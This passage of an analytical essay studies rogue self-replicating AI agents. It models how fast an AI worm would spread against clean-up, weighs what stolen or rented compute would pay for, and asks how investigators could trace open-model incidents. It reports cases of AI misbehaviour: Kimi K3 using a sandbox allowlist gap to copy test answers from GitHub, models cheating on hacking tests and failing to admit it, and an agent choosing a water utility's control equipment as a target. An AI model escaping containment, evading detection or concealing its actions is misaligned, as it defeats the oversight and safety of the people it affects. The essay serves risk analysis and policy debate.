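Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher. He found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Some of the alarm came from a larger claim in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. According to IBTimes UK, he was describing a more capable version of the swarm behind the Hugging Face attack, which used closed frontier models. The October study doesn't support that timetable for a small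 open model.

### Spread against removal

A simple growth model shows what "a doubling time of days" would mean for defenders. Let N be the number of machines running the agent. If each one leads to r new ones per day, and people remove them at a rate d per day, then

dN/dt = (r − d)N, which gives N(t) = N₀e^((r − d)t),

where N₀ is the starting number. The infection grows if r is larger than d and dies out if it is smaller. A doubling time of T days without removal corresponds to r = ln 2 / T, so a three-day doubling time means r ≈ 0.23.

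Past clean-ups give some idea of realistic values for d. Mirai was a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) made up of household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures showing that 92 per cent of infections were gone after 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, against 74 per cent when customers received no notification. If the removal rate was constant, d was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 without notification. The table starts with 100 machines and a three-day doubling time.

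| Removal rate d (per day) | Machines after 30 days |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 102,000 |
| 0.10 (Mirai, no notification) | about 5,100 |
| 0.18 (Mirai, quarantine) | about 460 |
| 0.20 | about 250 |
| 0.30 | about 13 |

Even if an impressive campaign removed nearly a fifth of the infected machines every day, their number would still more than double in a month. A little more effort, raising the daily removal rate from 0.20 to 0.30, would cut the final number to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be.

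The Mirai quarantine would stop an agent that takes longer than ln 2 / 0.18 days to double, or a little under four days, so it would narrowly fail against one that doubles every three days. The slower clearance without notification would stop only an agent that takes longer than seven days to double. Anthropic's forecast of "days" could fall on either side of these thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether ordinary quarantine and cleanup would be enough.

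The comparison with Mirai also understates how hard containment would be. Mirai lived in a device's working memory, so restarting the device cleared it, whereas an agent that stores its weights on disk would probably survive a restart. Providers also have to know which customers are infected before they can quarantine them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of infected machines doubled every three days, 100 would become about 1,000 in that time, before removal began.

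On the other hand, the formula assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines. The worm built by Guan and colleagues grew roughly in a straight line at first, then slowed as it ran short of easy targets, so steady doubling is still an assumption. Suppose that only K machines are vulnerable and that a cleaned machine can catch the infection again. The equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN,

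and the infection settles at K(1 − d/r) machines when r is larger than d. Take two million vulnerable devices, about as many as Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, had infected at its peak. With a three-day doubling time and the Mirai quarantine, about 440,000 of them would be running the agent at any time. Owners and providers would keep cleaning devices, and the agent would keep getting back in.

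### What changes the two rates

Patching lowers r, and it also lowers K because a repaired device leaves the vulnerable pool. Better passwords do the same, and Engadget reports that Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Bailey recommends both of these traditional defenses, along with isolating devices from one another. Each patch is less useful against an agent that can look for another way in, though a well-defended device still isn't easy to break into. Some devices may not get patches at all, such as a $55 box from an unknown brand.

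The model's slow running speed also keeps r down. Anthropic estimated that at the speed of its TV boxes, setting up a new working model would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. Ordinary malware can start work within seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work even at the fastest of these speeds. But the copies would work in parallel, so the spread could take far less time. Growing from one machine to two million takes 21 doublings, or 63 days at three days per doubling, if nobody removes any copies and targets don't run out.

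Learning as it spreads could push an agent over the threshold from shrinking to growing. According to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, success in one of Anthropic's tests rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when new copies received records of what their predecessors had done. If each copy makes one attempt every 71 hours and succeeds with probability p, the population multiplies by 1 + p each time. It doubles every 5.5 days at 45 per cent and every 3.4 days at 84 per cent. The Mirai quarantine would shrink the first population but would not stop the second from growing. This calculation combines measurements from different experiments and leaves out the time needed to find and enter a device, so the exact figures mean little. But copies can improve by passing on notes, without anyone retraining the model, and a modest improvement may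 be enough to keep the population growing despite a quarantine.

Tom's Hardware suggests that an agent's designer, or the agent itself, could also use ordinary code for routine steps and call on the model only when something unexpected happened. This would avoid much of the slowness, so the set-up times above may overstate how long defenders would have.

Large file transfers, by contrast, raise d. An AI model takes up gigabytes, and a model divided among several devices produces constant traffic between them. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off that favours defenders, since an agent that copies itself quickly is easier to notice. Receiving several gigabytes in an evening looks normal for a TV box, which could be playing a film, but sending that much to strangers' devices looks odd, and an internet provider could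 spot it without knowing anything about AI.

Such transfers are harder to pick out among servers. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, but companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size, and Palisade's agents transferred them in several ways. Some agents decided without prompting to download the weights from Hugging Face, which would look like any other customer's download. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a security team that needs days to notice an intrusion would have to rely on automatic alarms or on the agent running out of suitable machines.

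### Hidden clusters and the price of computing power

The agent considered so far steals its computing power, which gives the owners of the stolen machines a reason to want them back. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) also considered agents that buy or rent their own hardware with money earned, for example, through online fraud. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming numerous, and judged that the authorities would have great difficulty shutting them all down if they spread over many small, hidden clusters of chips. In the growth model, d could be very low for these agents, because a company renting out hardware has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

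The main argument on the other side is that a weak agent would stay small because it couldn't afford to grow, whether or not anybody hunted it down. An agent that pays rent has to earn the money, and a trailing model would be competing for work with stronger models run by companies with plenty of money and more efficient hardware. TechRadar mentions the idea that an agent might support itself through a digital freelancing service, but few customers would choose it if a better model did the same work for less. Those companies also want the same chips and can outbid it for them.

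Stealing computing power would help a spreading model less than one might expect. Anthropic estimated that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with more than two million devices, would provide about as much computing power for running models as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Air and colleagues estimated that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, so renting the equivalent of the whole botnet would cost roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day, which a medium-sized company could afford. An agent could steal better hardware than Kimwolf's television boxes, but the owners of such hardware watch their machines more closely.

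Even so, the economic argument gives more reason to doubt that an agent could grow than that it could survive. An agent can survive without outcompeting its rivals if it covers its costs. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would have to bring in $24 to $48 a day. A moderately successful fraud would cover this. The strongest models also compete less in fraud, because their developers try to make them refuse. The agent's rivals would mostly be human criminals, who can use the same open models and switch to better ones as they come out. An agent that kept its original weights would gradually fall behind them, although it might learn to switch too.

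METR and the economic sceptics could therefore both be right, because a trailing model could have too little money to become powerful and still be very hard to find.

### Infections that outlast their makers

The Conficker worm, which involved no AI, shows that an infection can last long after its makers lose control of much of it. It began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of them. Infected machines regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. A group of technology companies, researchers and internet authorities worked out the lists in advance and took over the addresses, which cut the worm's makers off from much of their network.

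Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years later, although the attackers had long since abandoned them. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. If the number of infected machines started at about six million (estimates vary), it fell by less than 0.1 per cent a day on average, roughly two hundred times slower than Mirai infections did under quarantine. Conficker had become almost harmless, so its victims had little reason to remove it.

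That safety depended on the worm needing outside instructions. A weight-based replicator carries the model that makes its decisions, so cutting it off from its creator would not disarm it, and an ownerless agent by definition has no operator. Bailey's version, in which small programs take instructions from a model elsewhere, would be much more like Conficker. The worm that Guan and colleagues built would be too, if defenders could reach all of its GPU machines. An agent that depends on a few powerful machines can spread faster and reason better, but defenders can seize those machines. A fully distributed agent has no such central machines to seize, but on present hardware it would take more than 15 minutes to write a few paragraphs.

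### What could be contained

A small replicator on household devices would probably do limited damage. Even millions of these devices would add up to very little computing power, and the models that fit on them are much weaker hackers than the open models discussed in the last section. A worm that moves between company servers could do more damage. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya, a 2017 worm with a fixed set of attacks and no AI, caused more than $10 billion in damage, which society absorbed. An AI worm that could tailor its attacks might cost more, and could do much of its damage in the days before anyone understood what it was.

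Whether people could halt the spread depends on how fast the agent multiplies. An agent that takes a week or more to double would probably die out under ordinary clean-up, at least if it were no harder to remove than Mirai. Stopping one that doubles in about four days would take an organised quarantine by internet providers, and stopping one that doubles in under three would take a more effective response than the campaign against Mirai. Current small models are slow and unreliable enough that halting them looks likely. That could change within months if Anthropic's projection is roughly right, while the devices already in people's homes will stay there for years. Agents that spread between servers can copy themselves too fast for people to respond, and for now the shortage of vulnerable GPU machines probably limits them more than anything defenders do.

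Removing every copy is unrealistic. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* quotes Anthropic's researchers advising people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", and Conficker suggests this is right even for a worm its makers have abandoned. The published weights would remain available anyway, and nobody could confirm that every copy was gone, because an inactive copy on a private machine can't be detected from outside.

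## Whether people would recognise the incident and take it seriously

The third condition is that people recognise the incident as a warning. Someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI that nobody told to act that way, and find it alarming. The attack on Hugging Face met all three requirements, but OpenAI supplied much of the evidence and told the public that the attack mattered. There would be no company to do this if the agent were running on a downloaded model.

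### Noticing

Victims sometimes notice an incident before the operator does. In July, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI held the agents' records. Someone running an open model at home is unlikely to monitor it even as closely as OpenAI did.

An operator who does notice an incident may see no reason to announce it. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, describes an escape from 2019. His co-founder was testing a prototype agent on his home network when the agent found the control page of a sound card, searched the web for the default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let the agent leave the network and scan other systems. Antani told Axios about it in August 2026, when large laboratories were admitting to similar incidents, and described it as nothing new.

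Asking the agent what it did is less reliable than monitoring it. Axios reported in July that when AISI questioned models that had cheated on its hacking tests, they often failed to admit it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The more damage an agent does, the more likely somebody is to notice. If part of a rogue agent were running on a television box, the owner might notice only that the television was slow. A hospital whose files had been locked would notice within hours, but it would call the attack ordinary ransomware, as most such attacks are.

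### Why an open model is harder to trace

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the provider controls or can audit. If the provider has kept records, it can search for requests that match the time and content of an attack, find the account that sent them and read what the customer asked for. OpenAI solved the July case in roughly this way. KQED reports that the company's own investigation identified its models as the attackers. Testers with good records can do the same. When agents misbehaved during AISI's exercise, the institute could review 122 runs by seven models and publish a technical report.

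No provider keeps logs of what an open model does on a private machine. The operator may have logs, but either the operator or an agent that controls the machine could delete them before anybody asks.

The developer of an open-weight model can't disclose who was running it. If an agent built on GLM-5.2 broke into a bank, Z.ai might recognise its model from the evidence, but it would know no more than the bank about who had started the agent. The operator might know that their agent was responsible, but would risk a lawsuit or prosecution by coming forward.

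Someone may also have retrained the model since the developer published its weights. An investigator who seizes the machine can compare its model file with the published ones. Retraining usually changes each weight only slightly, so the comparison would often identify the original model. But it might not show whether the retraining had made the agent reckless, so the developer and the user could blame each other. An investigator who has only the victim's records could not make the comparison.

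Investigators will suspect a human operator first, because criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers. An owner who was only careless may therefore look guilty of a deliberate attack. An owner who did intend the attack can claim that the AI acted on its own. Criminal law generally treats deliberate harm more severely than carelessness, so this excuse could be worth making even if a court only partly believed it. Someone could also prepare the excuse in advance by telling an agent to earn money however it can and deliberately not checking what it does.

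A ransomware case from 1 July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn without a provider's help. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot*, an essay on why some AI incidents change policy and others don't, the security company Sysdig found forensic signs that an AI agent had run the whole attack, which would make the attacker, called JadePuffer, the first documented case of its kind. Those signs don't show whether a person ordered the attack, although the ransom demand suggests that somebody expected to collect the money. JadePuffer was still at large in August.

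### Evidence that would settle the cause

When an agent breaks into a computer system, it may have acted on its own, a person may have told it to, or a test may have leaked onto the internet. The table lists the evidence one would expect in each case.

| Evidence | Rogue agent | Misuse | Misconfigured test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | An ordinary job that didn't require a break-in | Named targets, or an order to steal or damage | An exercise with targets that the tester believed were simulated |
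| Agent's working notes | The agent chooses the unauthorised step itself | The agent carries out a person's plan | Talk of flags, scores or answer keys |
| Human activity during the run | None, or attempts to stop it | Approvals and new orders at decision points | An automated start, with a tester's records |
| Money and data | Spent on the job or on more computing power, or left unused | Sent to accounts that a person controls | Test answers, or nothing |
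| Network access | Whatever the owner normally allows | Servers rented or hijacked for the attack | An error in a firewall or a list of permitted sites |

The original instructions are the most useful evidence and the easiest to destroy. Investigators can learn much less from the speed of an attack. The ARTEX intrusions ran far faster than any human could type, yet people had chosen the targets.

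A made-up example shows why the instructions matter so much. Suppose that 2 in every 100 break-ins by agents on open models are rogue and the rest are misuse. Investigators find no sign of human commands during the attack, which they would expect in 90 per cent of rogue cases and 20 per cent of misuse cases. The probability that this agent was rogue is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.08.

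So a break-in with no visible human involvement would still probably be misuse. Suppose that investigators also recover instructions for a harmless job, and that such instructions are 40 times as likely to turn up in a rogue case as in a misuse case. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that the incident is rogue rises to about 79 per cent. Without the instructions, a careful investigator looking at the first rogue incident would probably, and reasonably, report it as misuse.

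Some incidents also fit more than one category. *What Makes a Warning Shot* describes an attack on a large Mexican water utility in which the intruders used Claude to do most of the technical work. The security company Dragos found that they had not set out to reach the equipment that physically runs the waterworks. Claude identified that equipment by itself, judged it a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The break-in was misuse, but the agent chose its most dangerous part, and a police report would probably leave that choice out.

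People can also take a false alarm seriously, as the November rumour about superintelligence showed. A few alarms like that would make officials slower to believe a real one.

### The Kimi K3 test

The best-known escape by an open model so far was small. On 6 August 2026, Frontier Security, a US start-up, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left a test sandbox and fetched the answers to its test from the internet. Frontier had been testing the model's defensive skills with Inspect, free software that AISI publishes for building AI evaluations. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

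*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier's post on what happened. Kimi K3 examined its network connection and found that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, where programmers share code. It copied the test's official repository from GitHub and read the solution there. The sandbox had an allowlist of sites it let through so that a tester could install software. The list included GitHub and the standard sources of Python and Debian Linux packages.

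Kimi K3 did not attack any outside system or exploit an unknown software flaw, and the files it took were public. This is somewhat reassuring, but *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (Chivers, 2026) pointed out that the model may not be any safer than those that did attack somebody, because the answers it was looking for were freely available. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to get information that wasn't public. Frontier's test did not show what Kimi K3 would have done if the files on GitHub had been password-protected.

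Frontier and AISI disagreed over what was to blame. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a leak, but said that Kimi K3's use of it suggested that the model lacked its rivals' internal guardrails. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" in a statement to WIRED, reproduced in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). It said that users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it and that AISI publishes detailed guidance for doing so. It also told Bloomberg that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims and that the problems came from Frontier's settings, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier replied that it had not intentionally switched on internet access.

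AISI has the stronger argument about the sandbox, because the tester left GitHub reachable, whether or not that was intended. But the firewall setting explains only how the model could get out. The decision to copy the answers came from the model itself.

Singer's comparison with other models is weaker. To show that Kimi K3 had fewer guardrails, Frontier would have needed to put closed models in the same leaky sandbox and count how often each took the answers. AISI's tests are the nearest thing to such a count, and they found that every model tried to cheat sometimes. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. One escape by Kimi K3 isn't enough to calculate a comparable rate. It also matters whether Frontier had told the model to stay offline, which the press accounts leave out.

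This was an unusually easy case to trace. The tester was watching, had a record of the commands, knew which model it had loaded and was eager to publish. Even so, the two organisations disagreed about whether the model or the configuration was the main issue. If an agent had no owner, investigators would face the same disagreement without most of that evidence.

### How the press and officials received it

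Frontier ran the test by itself, and AISI had only written the software, but some reports got this wrong. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that AISI operated the environment, and Ding and Anderson called it one of AISI's test environments. The error makes the event sound more serious, since a model that escapes a government's containment is more worrying than one that finds a gap in a start-up's settings.

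The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* places the test in the UK and classes it as a hazard because no harm followed. But the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) groups Moonshot with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and says their models carried out unauthorised activities, including breaching Hugging Face. Anyone reading only the second entry could conclude that Kimi K3 hacked somebody. Researchers who later use such a database to count incidents would include some of these mistakes.

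The coverage was weary. Chivers wrote that Kimi K3 had "joined the rush to escape confinement". Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* said such escapes had felt alarming not long before but were now "a pretty common story". Paganini reported that a website named Felony Bench had started counting incidents and that by 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's admission, it listed seven each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

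The calmer reaction to Kimi K3 should not be over-interpreted, because it was proportionate. Kimi K3 had copied a public file, while the earlier agents had broken into companies. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that Frontier took the case more seriously because anybody can download the model. The American models had been unreleased or had run with weakened safeguards.

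Moonshot did not immediately respond to reporters. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* mentions lawmakers' concern about the whole run of incidents rather than this one. The main official response to Kimi K3 itself was AISI's rebuttal, which complained about the tester.

Governments also view these events through their rivalries. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticised Washington and Beijing for spending the week of OpenAI's admission arguing over whose models the world should use, when the most important news was what a model had done. China's security ministry later warned the public that their phones and computers could be an escaped AI's next targets, using OpenAI's July incident as its example (translation published by Sinocism). If the first ownerless agent runs on a Chinese open model, American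 officials may just as readily describe the danger as Chinese.

### When a narrow escape reassures

Research on near misses gives a reason to expect people to be complacent even when they know exactly what happened. A near miss in this research is an event that could well have ended badly but didn't, because of luck.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project who had put the schedule ahead of checking for design problems. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one and failed in another. In a third, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. Participants, who included NASA staff and contractors as well as students, rated the lucky manager about as highly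 as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

In another experiment, by Dillon and Tinsley, participants controlled a Mars rover with a severe dust storm forecast and chose whether to drive on or wait. Everyone saw the same figures for the chance of wheel failure, which was 40 per cent in a severe storm. The near-miss group also read a paragraph saying that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed. The researchers later reported in the Harvard Business Review that three quarters of the near-miss group drove on, against 13 per cent of the others. The near-miss group had understood the odds correctly but felt safer at those odds than the others did.

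Some of this could be sensible learning, an explanation Dillon and Tinsley considered. Surviving a danger is evidence that it is smaller than feared. Suppose someone is unsure whether 1 per cent or 10 per cent of rogue incidents turn into disasters, and ten incidents pass harmlessly. The odds in favour of the lower figure should rise by a factor of (0.99/0.90)¹⁰, or about 2.6. But this assumes that the eleventh incident is like the first ten. Next year's open models will be more capable than this year's, so harmless incidents with old models should shift the odds for new ones by much less.

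Near misses don't always reassure people. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that didn't happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. In a hurricane scenario, for instance, people might learn that earlier storms had left their street untouched (resilient) or that one had dropped a tree on a neighbour's car (vulnerable). Participants given the resilient version judged the next storm less dangerous and took fewer precautions. The vulnerable version cancelled that effect and encouraged precautions. The same pattern appeared in scenarios about cruises in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

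The Hugging Face attack fits either description. It did modest damage and OpenAI could switch its agents off, which suggests that the safeguards worked. But the attack wound down a week before OpenAI's alarm, for reasons METR could not establish, so luck may have played a part. The wording of the first official account could therefore affect how much people learn from an incident. If internet providers cleaned up a slow AI worm within a month, officials would have good reason to announce that the defences had worked. Meeting the second condition more fully thus makes this one harder to meet.

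People's reactions would depend on their background as well as on how the incident was worded. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, tested on 298 people recruited online, that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as resilient or vulnerable. Scores on the scale helped predict how respondents reacted to a disaster scenario. A PreventionWeb summary of the hurricane research adds that people with different experiences judge the same facts about a hazard differently. A security engineer who has dealt with a dozen runaway agents may therefore be less alarmed by an incident than a legislator.

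Participants in these experiments mostly made decisions about imaginary storms and spacecraft, with nothing at stake. The results show that the effect exists and in which direction it runs, but not how large it would be in a government with weeks to consider a real attack.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can come to accept a warning sign over several years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found gas damage to the rings after earlier flights, although the original design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the damage and decided that there was enough safety margin or that a backup ring would hold. They then accepted slightly more damage as normal, and each safe return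 seemed to confirm their decision.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but had gradually changed what counted as a problem, so nobody at the time saw a reason to stop. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Something similar may have happened with AI testing. If every model cheats now and then, evaluators get used to it and see an agent's strange behaviour as more cheating. That might explain why OpenAI's security staff saw no need to stop a suspicious test run in June. It would take an inquiry like Vaughan's to establish whether this was normalisation in her sense or just poor judgement on a busy day.

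People can be used to a danger and still take precautions against it. At Black Hat, Antani said that the large laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. Yet he and Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, also told Axios that companies should treat AI agents like insiders who might betray them, restricting their permissions and recording everything they do. One of Armadin's agents had tried to break out of the virtual machine that hosted its exercise, and Peña said his team had to learn to add guardrails. Both men sell products built on AI agents, so they have reasons to present escapes as manageable. But they still called for precautions, whereas the shuttle engineers accepted damaged seals without taking any.

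Such precautions protect the company that takes them. But if thousands of hobbyists dismiss a misbehaving agent as an ordinary nuisance and restart it, nobody can add guardrails for all of them.

People can also be alarmed by an incident and still not act because they think nothing will help. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, takes the July attack very seriously but concludes that attempts at control are futile, partly because most controls don't apply to models that people run on their own machines.

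### Ignored signals and mounting pressure

*What Makes a Warning Shot* claims that the July attack should not have surprised anyone, because people in authority had ignored similar signals over the previous nine months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month, and the congressional hearing that followed also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page technical document that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction.

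In the largest of these cases, between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. AI did about three quarters of the work. The essay calls the case wildly under-reported, which suggests that serious damage doesn't guarantee attention.

The essay argues that the July incidents drew attention because they made a good story and came from sources people believed. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves said that the events mattered, whereas little-known security companies reported the Mexican attack and only a few specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. The essay concedes that the Hugging Face attack was also more serious in one respect, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. Most of the earlier cases were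 also misuse, which people have known how to think about for decades. There are too few cases to tell how much of the attention was due to who reported the incidents and how much was due to what happened.

If the explanation is even half right, an open-model incident is less likely to work as a warning shot. The operator would be hiding or absent. The developer would have an interest in blaming whoever altered the weights, and closed-model companies would have an interest in exaggerating the danger. A small security company like Frontier would probably discover the incident, and the most authoritative institute in the field publicly contradicted Frontier's report.

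The opposing view is that repeated incidents build pressure even when each one seems to be forgotten. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, citing reports of earlier red flags inside the company. These had drawn no outside reaction at the time, but they became evidence of negligence once a larger event gave people a reason to look back. One incident can also bring others to light, as when OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records.

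The timing of incidents may explain why there is evidence for both views. Suppose that alarm fades by half every month and each incident adds one unit. If incidents come six months apart, the alarm from one has almost gone by the next, so the total never gets much above one unit. If they come every week, it builds up to between six and seven. Habituation would lower the weekly figure, because later incidents would add less than the first. The cases from November to June were mostly scattered and came from different sources, while those of July and August came within days of one another. A single ownerless incident in a quiet year could fade as quickly as the Chinese hacking campaign did. The same incident in the middle of a cluster might have much more effect, or go unnoticed among the others.

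### What polls could show

Polls could help to show whether people are becoming habituated or pressure is mounting, but a single poll taken after July 2026 would be of little use. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and was 50 per cent in 2025. Most of that rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT, and all of it came before the public had heard of a rogue incident. High concern in late 2026 would therefore not show that the July attack had caused it.

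A useful survey would put the same questions to the same people before and after several incidents. It could then test whether each new incident moves opinion less than the one before, as habituation predicts, and whether overall concern keeps rising, as it would if pressure were mounting. Both could happen, for example if concern rose from 50 to 58 per cent after one incident, then to 61 and 62 after the next two. The survey should also ask whether people want anything done and how much they care compared with other issues, because people who are worried about AI may still vote on something else, such as food prices.

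Researchers could test the near-miss effect now, using an invented incident. Half the respondents would read that defenders stopped a rogue agent, and the other half would read the same account, except that the agent stopped for reasons nobody understood. If the second group wanted more precautions, officials would know that the wording of their first statement about a real incident mattered.

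## Whether a small disaster brings useful policy

The fourth condition is a useful government response, meaning one that also lowers the risk from more capable systems. Public alarm doesn't guarantee this, because a government can respond with a task force that has no powers or a law that takes effect after the danger has changed.

### The argument for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander gave a four-step political argument for not yet campaigning against open-weight models.

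1. People hate paying to prepare for a threat, but once it has hurt somebody they demand action, often too much of it.
2. Campaigning before anyone is hurt therefore uses up political capital, and will probably fail anyway.
3. So advocates should press for early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock", a small disaster that precedes a larger one, would be too late.
4. Criminal misuse of open models can wait. Takeover by a superintelligent AI cannot, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and preparing for it could take years of research.

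There is good support for the claim that restricting open-weight models is politically risky. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed an open letter in favour of such models. Even milder measures failed before July. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. But the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so proposing it can't have hurt him much with his own party's voters.

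Alexander's evidence that people react strongly afterwards is weaker. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the attack on Hugging Face. The first two were full-scale disasters, and most governments had largely ignored the smaller ones that came before them. A bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, and the SARS coronavirus killed nearly 800 in 2002 and 2003.

A small disaster can produce useful policy, at least in the country that suffers it. In 2015 the coronavirus MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new diagnostic tests in an emergency, and it used this power within weeks when COVID arrived in 2020.

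### Whether a small case would come first

The argument depends on harm growing gradually enough for a small case to come before a catastrophic one. Alexander's own counterargument is that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for that to happen. How likely a small case is depends on how often people try. If attempts occur at random λ times a year, and T years pass between the first modest help and help great enough for catastrophe, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is

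1 − e^(−λT).

If this gap lasts three years, the illustrative figure calculated earlier, the chance of at least one attempt during it is 95 per cent if attempts come once a year on average, and 45 per cent if they come once every five years.

Criminal hacking happens every day, so small hacking incidents are certain, and Alexander expects them to be alarming enough. But a government worried about hacking could focus on securing computers and do nothing about pathogens.

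The first incident that people notice would also probably not be among the worst. In many kinds of disaster, the share of events that cause more than x in damage is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means more very large events. Suppose that an incident must cause $100 million in damage for people to notice it and $10 billion to count as a catastrophe. The share of noticed incidents that are catastrophes is then (0.1/10)^α, which is 1 per cent if α is 1 and 10 per cent if α is 0.5. These odds support Alexander's view, but they apply to a fixed distribution, and more capable models would shift it towards greater damage.

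Even when a smaller case comes first, people may have too little time to act on it. The WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of Windows computers on 12 May 2017, including many in British hospitals. NotPetya struck 46 days later through the same flaw, which Microsoft had patched in March. NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to enter patched computers. Although WannaCry had been a very clear warning, NotPetya still did more than $10 billion in damage.

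### Whether the argument covers rogue agents

All of Alexander's foreshocks are crimes by people who use an AI model as a tool. When he discusses an AI acting for itself, he means a superintelligence that waits until it can win. A clumsy rogue agent running on a trailing open model fits neither case, so his test doesn't settle whether it is safe to wait for one.

An agent that can't plan far ahead probably can't hide for long, and the agents behind the July attack left a message archive that investigators could read. Many people also run open models with few precautions, so we would expect minor accidents to be common and λ to be high.

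But criminals differ in skill and ambition, so their attacks vary in size, and most are petty. Copies of a popular open model share the same weights, so if a widely used harness made that model more likely to break rules, thousands of copies could start misbehaving in the same week. The first incident anyone noticed might then be large.

A small rogue incident is also a poorer guide to a large one. Investigators can learn from an anthrax attack that kills two people roughly how one that kills two hundred would work. But the rogue agents that people catch are the ones that couldn't hide or didn't try to, and the AI that Alexander fears most would hide well. Officials who had caught several clumsy agents would know that AI systems sometimes act without authorisation, but they might be no better at finding one that hid what it was doing. By Alexander's own test, then, work on preventing takeover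 can't wait for a crime or a rogue incident.

He also predicts that governments will react, but doesn't claim that they will react well. In his example of an anthrax attack that kills two people, he expects the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything". He expects hacking to end in a ban on open-weight AI. Such a ban would only partly meet the criterion for useful policy, because it wouldn't affect closed frontier models.

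### Who gains when a policy window opens

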